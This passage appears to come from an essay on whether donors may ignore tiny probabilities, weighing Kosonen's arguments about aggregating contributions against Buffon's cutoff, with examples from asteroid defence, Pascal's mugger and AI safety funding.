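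A rule that leads to the asteroid disaster is hard to defend, but the argument doesn't always justify the donor's gift. If 100,000 people give $10,000 each, they raise $1 billion and, on Kosonen's figures, lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is still below Buffon's cutoff. To reach the cutoff, they would need ten times as much money or a risk ten times as high. On current estimates, the risk may well be that high.

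The bigger objection is that nobody has said whose contributions to add together. Kosonen asks whether children or intelligent beings on other planets count, and whether the others have to contribute or only be able to. If the group is small, its members may face the same kind of dilemma with people outside it, such as future generations. If it is large enough, the cutoff excludes hardly any probabilities. What a donor should do also depends on distant strangers. For example, a person with the only launcher on Earth should ignore a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving everyone, but should fire if a million other people have launchers too.

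A billion payments to Pascal's mugger would all succeed or fail together, so counting contributions together does not by itself mean that everyone has to pay him. Each launcher, by contrast, adds a nearly independent chance of success. Gifts to AI safety are in between. They can fund different projects, but more money won't help if all the projects rely on the same mistaken idea.

Even with the right group, a donor needs a reason to act on the group's chance instead of her own. Kosonen mentions several possible reasons. Perhaps groups have duties, and each member has a duty to do her part. Perhaps people should follow whatever rule would have the best results if everyone accepted it. Or evidential decision theory may be right, in which case a person should choose the act that would be the best news about what will happen. If deciding to give $10,000 is strong evidence that a thousand similar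 people will do the same, the donor can expect $10 million in gifts and a reduction in risk of 10⁻⁷, which passes a cutoff of one in a billion. If the others have made up their minds for unrelated reasons, her decision is no evidence about them, and she can count only the 10⁻¹⁰ reduction from her own gift, which falls below the cutoff.

A donor who cares only about the results of her own choice will find the other reasons hard to accept, because she can't make the other 99,999 people give. If they do, the risk falls by almost exactly 1 in 100,000 whether or not she joins them. If they don't, her $10,000 lowers the risk by only 1 in 10 billion. A government or a large foundation doesn't have this problem, since it can spend the whole billion itself.
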